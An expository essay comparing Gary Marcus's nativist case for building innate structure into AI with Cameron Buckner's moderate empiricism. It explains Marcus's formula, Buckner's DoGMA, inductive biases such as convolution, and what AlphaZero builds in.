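# Cameron Buckner's dispute with Gary Marcus and other nativists over innateness in AI

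## Marcus's case for building more into machines

Nativists hold that important mental structure is innate, or present in a mind independently of learning, whereas empiricists think we get concepts and knowledge by applying general-purpose learning abilities to experience. Plato and Aristotle were already on opposite sides, and the rise of cognitive science revived the debate in the second half of the twentieth century. It has since spread to artificial intelligence (AI), where the innate part of a system is whatever its designers fix before training. The two sides disagree about how much designers should fix, and what kinds of things, if machines are to learn as people do.

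Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks designers should build much more into AI systems from the start. He came to AI from the study of child language. MIT Technology Review's *Can This Man Make AI More Human?* (2015) reports that, as a student of the psychologist Steven Pinker, he went through thousands of recordings of children's speech looking for errors such as "breaked" and "goed". These errors suggest that a child has learned a rule and is applying it to irregular verbs whose forms the child hasn't yet memorised. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Florida, takes the empiricist side. His book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* appeared in 2023, five years after Marcus's main paper on the subject.

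### What a network learns and what its designers fix

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and training adjusts these weights. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that most language models are trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in passages from an enormous collection of text. After each prediction, a learning rule adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. Programmers don't write the rules of English grammar into the network, and whatever it learns of them is stored in the weights.

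But a neural network's designers make many decisions before training begins. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) lists some of them: the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, what the input and output units represent, how each unit turns its inputs into an output, the learning rule, the learning rate, and the number of training examples.

Such decisions matter because data alone never determine what a learner should conclude. If five points lie on a straight line, the line fits them, but so do any number of curves that predict different positions for a sixth. An inductive bias is any assumption that makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in much this way in 1980, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the reasoning behind it to the philosophers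 David Hume and Nelson Goodman.

A bias can be hard or soft. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the difference with curve-fitting. A designer who permits only straight lines has imposed a hard limit, and the learner will fail on any data that bend. The alternative is to permit a long polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, and to have the learner minimise

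misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1.

The second term penalizes higher powers of x more heavily. When the data follow a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty leaves every coefficient from w₂ upwards at zero, but when the data curve, the higher terms improve the fit enough to outweigh their penalty. Wilson's example of a hard limit is convolution, a standard design for image recognition. The network must apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image, so whatever it learns about a shape on the left also applies on the right. Large language models rely more on soft preferences. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of an earlier article on language models, describes their biases as soft constraints from many sources, some specific to language and some useful for a variety of tasks.

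Domain-specific machinery suits one kind of subject matter, such as faces or grammar, while domain-general machinery applies to many kinds. In *Making sense of domain specificity*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) compare a dedicated face recogniser with the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". The rule does only one job, but it is domain-general because P and Q can be about anything.

### The formula and the blank slate

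Marcus's 2018 paper takes AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, as its test case, but its framework is meant for any mind or machine:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, the procedures a system can run from the start, such as a learning rule or a search method; *r* for innate representational formats, the forms in which the system can hold information, such as a grid of pixels or a branching tree; *k* for innate knowledge, such as the assumption that an object continues to exist when something hides it; and *e* for experience. Marcus does not specify the function f, and nobody has a scale for measuring the variables, so the formula serves as a checklist. It is useful because anyone who calls a system a blank slate must then specify which items the system starts without.

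For a "true blank slate", Marcus writes, *k* and *r* would be zero and *a* would be extremely small, perhaps a single operation that adjusts weights in response to reward. Everything else would come from experience. He ascribes essentially this view to John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who compared the mind to white paper. He also explains why no system could start with nothing built in. The No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so choosing an algorithm means assuming something about the problems it will face, and *a* cannot be zero. Stuart Geman and colleagues had shown something similar for *r* in 1992. The extreme case therefore mainly marks one end of a scale, and it is doubtful that any empiricist has ever held a view close to it. Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*,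 accuses nativists of "radical simplification" on this point.

Marcus's definitions allow each of *a*, *r* and *k* to be domain-specific or domain-general, so a large stock of general-purpose machinery would count as innate structure just as a grammar module would. He admits in the same paper that nobody knows how much of what is innate in humans is domain-specific, and he suggests that a mechanism for representing hierarchies might serve planning and movement as well as language. Four years later, in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, Marcus (2022) said more bluntly that to count as a nativist, one need only think that "some nontrivial stuff is innate". He guessed that humans have a mixture of domain-specific and domain-general innate structure.

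Marcus counts more views as nativist than Margolis and Laurence do. On their account, nativists and empiricists both accept innate learning mechanisms, but nativists also posit innate abstract concepts and, above all, innate domain-specific structure. Someone who thinks newborns have powerful general abilities but no concepts would therefore be a nativist by Marcus's definition but not by theirs.

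### Ten candidates and LeCun's answer

The paper grew partly out of a public debate at NYU on 5 October 2017 between Marcus and Yann LeCun, who then worked at NYU and Facebook. LeCun is a pioneer of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. The announcement by the organisers, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, was titled *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* It described critics of deep learning as believing that AI needs "much more innate domain-specific machinery", which is narrower than anything in Marcus's formula. The debate was friendly. Marcus recalls in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that he opened with a list of points they agreed on, which LeCun had approved earlier that day.

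They disagreed about another list, of ten things that Marcus thought AI might need from the start. He had combined computational building blocks from his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* with conceptual ones from the work of the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. The computational ones were structured algebraic representations, operations over variables, and a distinction between types and tokens. He also listed causality, contiguity in space and time, cost-benefit analysis, and translational invariance (the ability to recognise a thing wherever it appears). The remaining three were representations of objects, of their affordances, and of a group that included sets, places, paths, obstacles and lasting individuals.

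An operation over variables applies the same rule to whatever fills a slot. For example, the rule of adding "-ed" to form the past tense can apply to any verb, including one heard for the first time, and a child who applies it to "go" says "goed". The type–token distinction is the difference between dogs as a kind and a particular dog. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible, such as carrying water in a cup.

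Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* describes the classic evidence for innate representations of objects, a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman. They let infants a few months old watch a screen swing through 180 degrees until the infants lost interest, then placed a block in its path. In one version, the rising screen hid the block and stopped against it. In the other, the experimenters secretly removed the block and the screen swung all the way round. The infants looked longer at the second version, as though they had expected the hidden block to stop the screen. This is evidence of an early expectation about objects, but a critic can still ask what the infants had learned since birth.

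The items vary widely in generality, from operations over variables, which apply to any subject, to paths and obstacles, which concern the physical world. Most image-recognition networks already had one item, translational invariance, through convolution. Marcus later thought the list was too short and wished he had included time and perhaps the ability to read other people's intentions. Brenden Lake and colleagues had proposed similar starting points without taking a position on whether they are innate.

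When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed him, LeCun replied that none of the ten need be innate. This is Marcus's account, and he infers from it that LeCun wants *a*, *r* and *k* all to approach zero. *Deep learning structure and innate priors* (See, 2018) summarises a discussion at Stanford four months later between LeCun and the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning. There LeCun was less absolute, calling built-in structure a "necessary evil". It was necessary, he said, because a similar network without the constraints would do as well but take longer to train, and an evil because any assumption will be wrong for some of the data. He guessed that convolutional networks, his own best-known contribution, might be obsolete in ten years, and pointed out that the brain learns to detect edges in images without any innate convolution. LeCun therefore accepted that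 the networks of the day needed some structure but, unlike Marcus, expected better learning methods to make it unnecessary.

### Two research strategies

Marcus describes two ways to find out what innate structure to build into a machine. In the one he calls "reductive", engineers start with a system that performs a hard task well and remove innate structure piece by piece until only what the task requires is left. DeepMind worked this way in the series of programs that led to AlphaZero.

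Marcus has two worries about building less innate machinery into AI. First, having less of it is no better in itself. A baby ibex on a cliff face is safer with some built-in competence than with a flexible brain that must learn from falls, and a robot might just as well leave the factory able to walk. Second, if minimal machinery suffices for Go and chess, that is a reason to expect it to suffice for other two-player games with fixed rules and no hidden information, but the reason gets weaker as tasks become less like those games.

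The "top-down" strategy uses what psychologists and linguists have learned about minds as a source of hypotheses for machines. Noam Chomsky compared languages and concluded that learners need innate tree structures. Spelke's studies of infants led to Core Knowledge, the theory that infants start with a few innate systems for objects, agents, number, space and social beings. Marcus calls neither strategy inherently superior, but he thinks the field has neglected the top-down one and left the two badly out of balance.

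Marcus's evidence that AI researchers neglect innateness is mostly anecdotal. Chalmers searched Google for "nativism AI" and got a "did you mean" suggestion. The AI researcher Ken Forbus wrote to Marcus that the issue was "literally not on the table" for most of the field. Thomas Dietterich, another AI researcher, wrote to him that most people in machine learning found hand-written symbolic knowledge too heavy-handed to belong in a theory of general intelligence. On the AI Podcast episode *Gary Marcus*, Marcus said people had told him that working on the innate side would be cheating for someone in machine learning. He concedes that nobody really knows what AI researchers in general think. His better evidence comes from published work, where designers hardly ever discuss the dozens of features they build into every network as hypotheses about what a mind needs at the start.

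The linguist Norbert Hornstein, though sympathetic to Marcus, thought he had conceded too much by framing the question in terms of the *amount* of innate machinery. In *What's innate?* (2018), Hornstein argued that every learner needs a great deal of it, and that if the two sides compete over quantity, the empiricist wins by default because scientists prefer the theory with fewer parts. He wanted them to argue instead about which kind of machinery is innate. The ibex example partly answers him, since it shows why less innate machinery may be worse. But Hornstein's point is a deeper objection to the reductive strategy than Marcus's own, because counting the parts removed doesn't show which parts a different task would need.

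### Evolution, learning and the strength of the case

A common reply to nativists is that evolution is itself a slow form of learning, so whatever is innate was learned after all. Marcus considers this one of the weakest rejoinders he has heard. He argues that it stretches "learning" to cover everything that Locke, Plato and Chomsky ever proposed, and that by the same standard rock formations are products of learning too. Evolution, he says, is a means of building machinery with prior knowledge in it. This answers the objection about the word "learning", but engineers might still let an automated search discover the innate structure instead of writing it by hand. Marcus has no objection to that in principle. On the AI Podcast, he blamed the slow progress of simulated evolution on researchers who start it from almost nothing, and recommended richer starting material.

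Marcus does not oppose learning. He points out that Chomsky's proposed language acquisition device is a learning mechanism, one that sets a child's grammar from what the child hears. He also cites the Garcia effect, in which an animal that eats something and soon falls ill avoids the taste for a very long time. The animal can learn this aversion so quickly because it has innate machinery specific to food and illness.

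Marcus considers his negative argument strong and his positive one weaker. The negative argument is that DeepMind had removed less human knowledge from its programs than its talk of a blank slate implied, and would probably do worse if it removed the rest. He writes that these observations "seem indisputable", although the second is a prediction about an experiment for which he had no results. The positive argument is that DeepMind did better by adding suitable structure than it would have done without it, and that AI more broadly might benefit in the same way. Marcus acknowledges that nobody knew how far this generalises, since he knew of no systematic search for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many problems.

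That argument supports few of the ten items on his list. Success at board games is a reason to build in translational invariance, and perhaps structured representations, because the programs search through trees of possible moves, but it gives no support for building in causality or affordances. The case for those rests on what psychologists have found in children, and Marcus calls it "an open empirical question" whether artificial general intelligence requires similar machinery.

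## Buckner's redrawing of the nature–nurture question

Buckner (2023) will count *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* a success if readers finish it thinking that it is an open empirical question whether human-like AI requires innate domain-specific structures. He believes nativists have made the answer look obvious by attacking a version of empiricism that hardly anyone holds, so he begins by working out what the two sides actually disagree about.

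### Innate ideas and innate faculties

Buckner agrees with Marcus that no learner can start with nothing built in. Even the behaviourists, who refused to theorise about mental states, had to assume that animals have needs, sense organs, reflexes and a tendency to notice some things more than others, because conditioning can't begin until there is something to associate. The philosopher W. V. Quine, an empiricist himself, remarked that the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". If an empiricist is someone who posits no innate structure, then "there aren't really any empiricists", as Laurence and Margolis observe in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity* (2015).

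Buckner argues that Locke and Hume never held such a view. When Locke calls the mind blank, he means it has no ideas yet. He still thinks people are born able to combine simple ideas in several ways and to store them in memory. Hume likewise gives the imagination a large role and never suggests that we learn to have one. Buckner calls this position origin empiricism. It holds that the mind has no innate ideas but does have innate general faculties, which are abilities such as perception, memory, imagination and attention. The position concerns only where ideas first come from, so an origin empiricist can also accept that a person's existing ideas guide what they learn next. By this standard, the behaviourists were outliers among empiricists.

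Buckner takes his definition of the present dispute from Laurence and Margolis, two nativists who locate the disagreement in the innate concepts and domain-specific structure that their side adds to general learning mechanisms. Empiricists expect a small number of general-purpose systems to account for nearly all learning. Suppose a child acquires concepts of agents and numbers. An empiricist will say that the same processes produced both and that the concepts differ because the child's experiences did. A nativist may say that the child was born with one system for learning about agents and another for learning about numbers. Margolis and Laurence's *In Defense of Nativism* stresses that both views are theories of learning.

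The two sides can then argue about how many innate concepts and learning systems there are, and how domain-specific they are. Buckner judges specificity by the range of inputs that activate a mechanism. A prey detector that responds only to flies and only makes the tongue dart is highly domain-specific, whereas a memory store that can record any experience is domain-general.

### From copying to transforming

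Hume's best-known statement of empiricism is the Copy Principle, which holds that every simple idea, when it first enters the mind, comes from a simple sensory impression. Taken literally, this makes every simple concept a duplicate of something once seen, heard or felt. Buckner thinks the philosopher Jerry Fodor, one of the most radical nativists, read Hume literally and so made empiricism look weaker than it is.

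Under Buckner's replacement, the Transformation Principle, the mind's simple concepts first arise from "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions". A transformation changes the structure of its input, for example by discarding an object's position and size while keeping its shape. The learner starts with generic transformations, not tuned to faces, tribes or biological categories, and develops specialised ones through training. For Buckner, the main lesson of deep learning is that engineers can train one generic set of layered transformations to solve many problems that more nativist designs had failed to solve.

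Copying and transforming may rely on some of the same mechanisms. Buckner cites a 2022 analysis by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who found components of language models that continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in a text, such a component predicts B when A appears again. Some of these components also respond when the later item only resembles A, and they take part in abstract tasks such as translation.

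The new principle depends almost entirely on the word "domain-general". A child with an innate grammar would also form concepts by systematically transforming what they hear. The two accounts differ only over whether those transformations would work equally well on other subjects.

### A continuum with few people at its ends

Buckner places views on a continuum according to how many innate ideas they involve and how domain-specific those ideas are. Margolis and Laurence had already described nativism and empiricism as poles with no sharp cutoff between them, and noted that a theorist can be nativist about one subject and empiricist about another. Buckner adds a link between this continuum and engineering.

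Buckner puts an extreme reading of "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 blog post by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, at the empiricist end. Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that what matters in the long run is making use of more computation. On the extreme reading, the human knowledge that researchers built into their programs was useless or even harmful, and general intelligence will emerge from more data and computing power once they stop adding it. Buckner doubts that Sutton meant anything so strong. He prefers a milder lesson, that designers should favour changes that let a system turn extra computing power into better performance. This is compatible with a good deal of built-in structure.

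Plato and Fodor are at the nativist end. Fodor once held that nearly every concept expressed by a single word is innate, including the concepts of a carburetor and a quark. Chomsky's theories of the 1980s come next, with perhaps hundreds of innate grammatical principles and parameters. Laurence and Margolis suggest nearly thirty domains for which people may have innate concepts or learning systems, including disease, kinship, tools and social status. Core Knowledge theorists posit only a handful of general innate concepts, and Buckner puts Marcus near them, on the more domain-general side of nativism.

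Fodor's end of the continuum has almost as few defenders as the blank slate. Fodor himself later more or less gave up the view. Laurence and Margolis call it an outlier even among nativists, and they spend the last part of *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), their long defence of nativism, arguing against it. Rule and Piantadosi also reject Fodor's arguments in *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025). Buckner tries to avoid both extremes, and he thinks the evidence still permits a range of views on the empiricist side of the middle.

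He also compares the continuum to the amount of knowledge that programmers have written into AI systems by hand. That amount was high in the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers began questioning human experts and turning their answers into explicit rules, and deep learning has since reduced it sharply. The comparison is rough because, as Buckner acknowledges, the engineers who wrote those rules didn't think an expert's knowledge was innate, but had no way to make a machine learn it.

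Bayesian models are also hard to place. These programs learn by adjusting the probabilities of hypotheses, and their designers may supply a few very general hypotheses or thousands of specific ones. Researchers offered one Bayesian model of language learning as an alternative to rich innate grammar, but Hornstein complained that it contained, if anything, more innate structure than linguists of his school usually assume.

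### The DoGMA and the case of imagination

Buckner calls his position the DoGMA, for Domain-General Modular Architecture. It rules out innate ideas and concepts, and it commits him to explaining how a system gets abstract, domain-specific knowledge from experience through several active faculties whose inductive biases are domain-general. For engineers, this means building a system from semi-independent neural networks, each with its own wiring pattern or learning method and doing the job of one faculty. Buckner calls these networks modules, but in a weaker sense than Fodor's, since Fodor's modules are domain-specific and largely sealed off from the rest of the mind. He chose the acronym partly to warn empiricists that they should drop the DoGMA if the evidence turns against it.

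Each of the later chapters pairs a faculty with a philosopher: perception with Locke, memory with the medieval philosopher Ibn Sina, imagination with Hume, attention with William James, and empathy with Sophie de Grouchy. Buckner says that most existing systems model only one or two faculties beyond the basic network, and that nobody has yet combined them all. He expects new difficulties when engineers try, because the modules will compete for shared resources.

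Imagination is Buckner's best worked example. Fodor argued that thinking requires several operations that association alone cannot explain, such as producing an example of an abstract category or combining familiar ideas into a new one, like a unicorn. Hume attributed these operations to the imagination. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called that "cheating", on the grounds that someone who explains thought by association cannot appeal to such a faculty. In *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, Buckner replies that Hume was never restricted to association. But he grants that Fodor's complaint had some basis, since Hume never explained how imagination works.

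Buckner thinks neural networks can now supply part of the explanation. An image-recognition network compresses a picture, layer by layer, into a code that keeps abstract features and discards details such as pose, colour and size. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, contains a generator that does the reverse, starting from a code and filling in plausible details to produce a complete image. The generator is trained to produce images that a second network will misclassify as real. The website This Person Does Not Exist uses a GAN to show a new, realistic face of a nonexistent person each time a visitor reloads the page. A user can also rotate an object through poses that were absent from the training images by shifting the code in one direction. Buckner gave a related system Hume's examples, "winged horses, fiery dragons, and monstrous giants", and got dreamlike pictures with recognisable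 features of each.

This is good evidence that a system can produce new instances of a category without an innate concept of it, since nobody programmed the concept of a face into the network. It is weaker evidence about where categories come from, because people chose photographs of faces for it to learn from.

There is also some doubt about whether Buckner has solved the problem Fodor posed. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a set of comments from a 2024 panel on the book (posted in 2025), distinguishes that problem from what a GAN does. If someone has often heard a bell before being fed, the thought of a bell may bring on the thought of food, and Fodor wanted to know how that history affects the present thought. A GAN instead goes from the general idea of a bell to a picture of a particular bell. The comments also cite tests of how well image generators combine ideas. In one from 2023,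 people judged on average that only about 22% of 1,350 images made by OpenAI's DALL-E 2 matched prompts describing a relation, such as one thing touching another. Newer systems have since replaced the ones tested, but the distinction between Fodor's problem and what a GAN does doesn't depend on those scores.

### Winning by definition

In his late 2022 post on myths about innateness, Marcus rejects the idea that people who believe only in domain-general innate structure aren't nativists. He was writing about recent exchanges on Twitter and names no opponent, but his objection applies to any definition like Buckner's. He jokes that anyone can win the argument by defining "empiricism" to cover every possible process and "nativism" to cover only "literal neural blueprints for entire brains".

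The objection is strong. Suppose psychologists discovered that humans are born with half a dozen elaborate faculties, each with its own wiring, and that chimpanzees lack several of them. Marcus would see this as strong evidence for nativism, but by Buckner's definition it would be strong evidence for empiricism, provided that each faculty worked on any subject. Buckner's definition would also make one of Marcus's favourite pieces of evidence much less relevant. Marcus points out that a chimpanzee raised among humans doesn't develop a human mind, and concludes that humans have innate learning mechanisms that chimpanzees lack. An origin empiricist can accept this conclusion and still ask whether those mechanisms are general.

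But Marcus's own definition makes it just as easy for nativists to win. He argues in the same post that at least one learning mechanism must be innate, since otherwise each would have to be learned through another, without end. He concludes that anyone who doesn't believe in magic is "already, like it or not, a nativist". This leaves no empiricists, the result Laurence and Margolis wanted to avoid. Their definition can hardly be a trick to help empiricists, because they go on to give seven arguments that nativism is true under it. It is also close to the definition in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, which describes nativism as the view that important elements of our understanding of the world are innate. On the face of it, a capacity to store memories is not such an element.

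Buckner is less fair to Marcus's formula. He presents it as a formal version of the behaviourist reading of empiricism, but the formula is only a checklist, and the blank slate is one way of filling it in. Another is origin empiricism, which posits no innate knowledge but a good stock of general-purpose algorithms. Buckner is right that Marcus chose the wrong values for Locke, whose faculties do much more than adjust weights by a single operation. He could also have objected that the formula has no variable for domain specificity, his main concern.

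Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, complain that Buckner never states the DoGMA formally. Without a formal statement, they argue, researchers will struggle to derive predictions from it or judge how it applies to AI systems. They suggest that he either express it in a framework such as Marcus's or, more plausibly, devise a new one. A new framework seems necessary, because a list of algorithms wouldn't show how the faculties interact or how general a faculty has to be.

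Buckner also sets no limit on the number of faculties. In their 2023 paper, Margolis and Laurence call a mechanism functionally specific if it does only one kind of job, whatever the subject. Memory, as Buckner describes it, is functionally specific because it stores and retrieves, but can do so with any experience. Margolis and Laurence add in a note that a theory is less empiricist the more innate mechanisms of this kind it contains. By that standard, each faculty Buckner adds moves him a little towards Marcus. His continuum doesn't show this movement because it measures only innate ideas. The DoGMA could still turn out to be false if human-like learning proved impossible without some innate concept, but Buckner can answer many lesser failures by adding another faculty.

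### What the success of neural networks supports

Buckner hopes to turn the philosophical dispute into an experiment. Engineers could program abstract knowledge into some systems by hand, give others only general abilities to learn from experience, and compare the results. Grimmer (2026), in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, argues that the recent success of neural networks is not a fair test of this kind. Engineers normally start a network from something like a blank slate and train it on enormous amounts of data, so they impose a broadly empiricist way of learning "by engineering fiat". Grimmer instead proposes adding a process modelled on evolution, which can shape what the networks start with.

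*Empiricism in the foundations of cognition* (Childers, Hvorecký and Majer, 2021) follows the debate from Chomsky's dispute with Quine to deep learning, and concludes that deep learning gives empiricists little support. Buckner notes that the paper links deep learning to behaviourism, whereas he links it to philosophers who believed in innate faculties. Its conclusion is therefore more damaging to the older empiricism than to his.

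Rothschild's (2026) assessment in *The New Associationism* is more favourable, but it creates a different problem for Buckner. Rothschild finds that learning from evaluative feedback underlies systems as different as language models and game-playing programs, and takes this to support a modest associationism, in which one gradual, error-driven mechanism operates across many domains. If that is right, the success of deep learning is at least as good a reason to believe in a single general mechanism as in Buckner's collection of faculties.

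### Two hard cases

Buckner admits that the gap between moderate nativists and moderate empiricists has "substantially narrowed", and that one person's "slightly nativist" may be another's "mostly empiricist". His examples include the concept OBJECT, from Core Knowledge, and Merge, from Chomsky's later linguistics.

Buckner counts OBJECT as fairly domain-general because it applies to a wider range of things than DISEASE or KINSHIP does. Margolis and Laurence reject this way of counting. They argue that a mechanism's generality depends on how many separate subjects it deals with, not how large each subject is. A mechanism for learning about animals wouldn't become more general if there were more animals, or more species. Similarly, a mechanism for learning about physical objects is exactly as domain-specific as one for learning about tools, even though every tool is a physical object. By their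 count, Core Knowledge remains plainly nativist, though it posits fewer innate systems than they would. The negative half of Buckner's position rules out innate concepts however widely they apply, so it leads to the same classification and makes OBJECT an easier case than he suggests.

Merge, a rule for joining structured representations into larger ones, is a harder case. A speaker uses it to combine words into a phrase and to put that phrase inside a sentence. From the early 1990s Chomsky tried to reduce the innate principles specific to language to perhaps Merge alone, and he later seemed to accept that it might be useful outside language too. If so, Merge works the same way on any subject, like the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". It is also an operation rather than an idea, so neither half of the DoGMA excludes it. A theorist who posited Merge and no other special machinery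 for language would be an empiricist about language by Buckner's definition, though Chomsky insists that the capacity is innate and unique to humans. This strange result is the best evidence for Marcus's charge that such definitions make nativism too narrow.

Buckner can still distinguish the two sides by how they would build Merge into a machine. He says nativists prefer to write such assumptions by hand as explicit symbols, while empiricists prefer to build them into the overall structure of a network. But elsewhere in the chapter he treats whether thought is symbolic as a separate dispute between rationalists and empiricists, and a person could take either side without believing in innate ideas. The difference does matter to engineers. Marcus recommends hybrid systems that join neural networks with hand-written rules and knowledge taken from developmental psychology, whereas Buckner wants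 every module to be a network.

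## What is built into AlphaZero and other neural networks

AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero combine a neural network with hand-written rules and a search procedure, so both sides can cite them as support. To judge each side's claims, it helps to know what DeepMind's engineers built in and what happened when researchers later removed parts of it.

### How convolution works

In Go, two players place black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. A player captures a stone by occupying every empty point next to it. Suppose a network has to find black stones that are one move from capture. If a layer connects each point to every point, including itself, it needs 361² = 130,321 weights and must learn the pattern separately at each point. A convolutional layer can instead apply the same filter, a 3×3 grid of nine weights, at every point. Real networks have many filters in each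 layer, but they reuse each one across the board.

For example, suppose a black stone counts as 1, a white stone as −1 and an empty point as 0. The filter has a 2 in the centre, −1 above, below, left and right, and 0 in the corners. At each point, the network multiplies the nine weights by the values beneath them and adds the results. The total is 5 only when a black stone has white stones on three sides and an empty point on the fourth (2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0).

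The filter has the property

f(Tx) = T f(x),

where x is the board, f is the filter and T is a shift, say one point to the right. Moving the stones and then applying the filter gives the same result as applying the filter and then moving its output. Mathematicians call this equivariance. Invariance is stricter, f(Tx) = f(x), and means that the output doesn't change at all. Networks get closer to it by pooling, which summarises neighbouring outputs, for instance by keeping only the largest. Marcus and Buckner both speak of "translational invariance" without separating the two.

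Convolution assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, and small filters also assume that nearby points matter most to each other. Both assumptions can fail. For example, a black stone on the edge of the board has only three neighbours, and engineers usually fill in the missing points with zeros. If two of those neighbours are white and the third is empty, the stone is one move from capture, but the filter gives 4 instead of the 5 it would give away from the edge. The filter also gives 4 for an empty point surrounded by four white stones, so the network needs other filters to tell the two apart.

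Chess violates the assumptions more seriously. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in the AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, that a pawn can move two squares only from its starting row and that a queen can cross the whole board in one move. A 3×3 filter covers only adjacent squares, so a network has to stack several layers to connect distant ones.

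The equation also applies to data that aren't spatial. In a sound recording, T can be a delay, and a filter that slides along the recording will pick out the same sound whenever it occurs. Buckner says convolution probably makes learning more efficient on any data with a group-like structure, which roughly means that the data have transformations you can combine and undo, as a shift to the left undoes a shift to the right.

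### Other biases in neural networks

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, list several other biases of this kind. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and uses the same weights at every step, so T is a shift in time. A transformer, the design behind most language models, uses soft attention to set how much each part of the input affects every other part. Here T is a permutation, so shuffling the inputs only shuffles the outputs. A transformer therefore has no information about order or position unless its designers add some. Depth, or having many layers, is a different sort of bias, which builds in the assumption that complicated functions are made of simpler ones.

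Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure as "training data in disguise", because a learner with less of it can often compensate with more data. For instance, engineers can get translation invariance without convolution by training a network on shifted copies of each image.

Buckner reproduces most of Goyal and Bengio's list of biases to show that deep learning researchers openly welcome general-purpose biases. He presents the list as recommendations, but Goyal and Bengio describe these biases as already in use. Their recommendations are in another list, which includes treating high-level variables as causes and storing knowledge as reusable functions over abstract variables. These are close to causality and operations over variables, two of the ten items on Marcus's list. Goyal and Bengio want networks to implement them, as Buckner would, but the overlap makes his contrast between deep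 learning's biases and the nativists' proposals less sharp.

### The parts of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Each program has a network that takes a position and outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, a prediction of the game's result. The network starts with random weights and learns from games the program plays against itself.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations. It favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that evaluation to update its estimate of every move on the path there. After 1,600 such simulations in AlphaGo Zero, or 800 in AlphaZero's training, the program chooses a move according to how often the search tried it. Training then adjusts the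 weights to reduce

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted result v and the actual result z. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match π, the proportions in which the search tried each move. The third penalises large weights θ. The network thus learns to imitate the search, and the improved network makes the search stronger.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They say it started "tabula rasa", the phrase Marcus objects to, but they also list the knowledge of Go they built in. The table compares how Marcus and Buckner classify each part, using the letters from Marcus's formula (*a* for algorithms, *r* for representations and *k*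 for knowledge).

| Part | What it does | Marcus | Buckner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Explores moves and replies | Innate, a mixture of *a* and *r* | Fits empiricism if it works equally well in many other domains |
| Convolution | Applies the same filters across the board | Innate | Fits empiricism if it also applies by default to other kinds of data |
| Layer settings | Fix the size and arrangement of the convolutional layers | Innate, with values suited to Go | "More suspect" if tuned to Go, but perhaps not knowledge |
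| Board symmetries (AlphaGo Zero only) | Treat rotated and reflected positions as equivalent | Innate, arguably a mixture of *a* and *k* | Not discussed |
| Rules and board structure | Supply the legal moves, the resulting positions and the score | Innate, *r* | Not discussed |

The most important thing Buckner's answer leaves out is the rules. By his own test, a simulator of Go is about as domain-specific as his fly detector. He could reply that the rules belong to the program's environment, since people don't have them innately either. But people can learn the rules of a new game, whereas AlphaZero, as Marcus points out, needs programmers to supply them.

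Buckner may have conceded too much about layer settings. Silver and colleagues took AlphaGo Zero's network design from image recognition, but tuned the search settings to Go by automated optimisation. For AlphaZero, they used the same network design and settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), except for the format of the inputs and outputs and the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls it surprising that a single architecture can play all three.

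Marcus goes further and counts the tree search as new evidence for the nativist view that language learners need innate tree structures. This argument is weak. A search tree represents possible futures and a grammatical tree represents the parts of a sentence, so a program's need for one is little evidence that a child needs the other. Marcus himself doubts that Monte Carlo tree search is innate in humans, and suggests that people learn to think ahead in games.

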